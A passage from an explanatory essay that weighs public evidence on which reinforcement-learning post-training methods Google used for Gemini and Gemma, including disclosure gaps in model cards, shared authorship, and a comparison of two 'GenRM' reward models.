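Google therefore disclosed more about rewards between Gemini 1.0 and 2.5, then less in the cards for Gemini 3. In those later cards it disclosed more about risks. The 3.7 Flash card has a long table of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a separate report gives further detail. None of this is evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon, which have separate entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. The index lists the Argon card as last updated on 13 October 2026.

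### "Not disclosed" and "not used"

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on how open they are about their models. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google earned a point on 8 of the first 35 questions, which mostly cover data, computing power and the stages of development. To explain why it withholds some information, Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data, and that exact compute figures could reveal its approach to competitors.

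Google did earn the points for describing its training stages and their purposes. It named SFT and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback but didn't identify an algorithm. A developer can therefore get full marks on both questions without disclosing anything that distinguishes BOND from PPO. Google doesn't say why it omitted the algorithm's name, though its concern about competitors would apply here too.

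A method's absence from Google's reports is stronger evidence that Google didn't use it if Google usually names the methods it uses. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Google used a method, then finds no mention of it. If Google names 80% of the methods it uses, the reader's estimate should fall to 17%. If Google names only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 47%. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* named BOND, WARM and WARP in 2025, while the Gemini 2.5 report from the same year named no reinforcement learning algorithm. A method's absence from a report is therefore better evidence that it wasn't used for Gemma than that it wasn't used for Gemini.

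Google could still name a Gemini model's algorithm in a later paper, as it did for Gemma 1.1, so a method published after a model's release could have been used to train that model.

Google's *Gemma 4*, a summary of that model's training data, describes the post-training data as instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data. The Gemini 3 Pro model card has almost the same sentence. This standard wording would be true of a model trained with either BOND or REINFORCE, so the match is not evidence that Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 share an algorithm.

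### What the indirect evidence is worth

Shared authors are weak evidence that Gemini used a method, though outsiders often cite them. People who invented a method and also worked on Gemini's post-training had the knowledge and opportunity to use it there. But Gemini's reports credit a very large team, whose members worked on everything from chips to safety tests, so some of the same names almost inevitably appear on Google's method papers, even for methods that Google tried and dropped.

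Experiments on Gemini models show that a method can run on Google's systems at that scale. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train versions of Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash to correct themselves. But they started from existing models, so their experiments don't show how Google trained the originals. At most, the experiments make it more plausible that Google used SCoRe in later models.

The work on generative verifiers is even weaker evidence. Three of the researchers, including the project's leader, did the work as interns at Google, and Zhang and colleagues thank two people for helping with the infrastructure for their Gemma experiments. They had access to Google's computing resources and advice from its staff, but this doesn't show that a product team adopted their verifier.

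The connection between Gemma and Gemini is more substantial. The Gemma 3 Technical Report describes its models as co-designed with the Gemini family, and some Gemma and Gemini models share a tokenizer. The two teams have probably exchanged post-training methods, but co-design could refer mainly to architecture, data or infrastructure. The two families also have different constraints. Gemma models are small and can learn from a larger teacher, but Google has no stronger model to teach its largest Gemini. Merging several complete policies, as in WARP, also takes much more compute for a very large model.

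A statement from someone who trained a Gemini model could establish which method was used if it named both the method and the release, as the BOND paper does for Gemma 1.1. A general remark that Gemini benefits from DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning would not be enough, because it would be true whichever method Google chose.

Google plausibly used some of these methods, or close relatives, for Gemini. The case is strongest for BOND, WARM and WARP, because Google used them for Gemma 3 at about the time it was developing Gemini 2.5. But this inference assumes that Google used similar methods for both model families, and it doesn't show which Gemini release might have used them.

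### The methods outside Google

Google doesn't name SLiC-HF, RSO, IPO, Nash-MD or ReST in its accounts of post-training for Gemma or for the Gemini models in the table above. Those accounts don't cover Google's other systems. Gulcehre and colleagues, for example, developed ReST for machine translation and tested it on an internal Google dataset, so a translation product is a more natural place to look for it than a chatbot. But the experiment doesn't show that Google used ReST in a translation product.

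Some of these methods are easier to trace in other people's research than in Gemini. The training library TRL, from the AI company Hugging Face, includes the normalized hinge loss from the RSO paper, although this doesn't show how many developers use it.

Researchers have also reused parts of the methods. BoNBoN uses IPO's loss, *ReST-RL* uses ReST's filtering, and WIND uses the game from Nash learning. These papers show that other researchers found the ideas useful, but they don't show whether any company trained a released model with them.

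A shared name can be misleading here as well. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun describes using a "GenRM" to train a released model, and this is also Zhang and colleagues' name for their generative verifier. The two work differently:

| | Zhang and colleagues' GenRM | StepFun's GenRM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One solution to a problem | An answer and a fixed reference answer |
| Judgement | Whether the solution is correct | Which answer is better |
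| Training | Predicting the next token in good checks and verdicts | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on preference pairs |
| Main use | Best-of-N sampling | Reward for tasks without a checkable answer |

StepFun's loss for the preference pairs is similar to an ordinary reward model's. Its GenRM is therefore a hybrid of a generative verifier and a Bradley-Terry model, and covers the open-ended tasks that Zhang and colleagues left out. Because the reference answer is fixed, the policy's opponent doesn't improve during training as it would in Nash learning.

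StepFun also published tests of individual parts of its reward system. Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, using a model to verify science and maths answers gave results 2% better on average than using a standard answer-matching program. In a 200-step test, adding a component called MetaRM to the GenRM improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. The runs were short, but they compare reward systems directly. A similar test of Gemini's Critic would show how much AI feedback adds to a reward model trained on human preferences.
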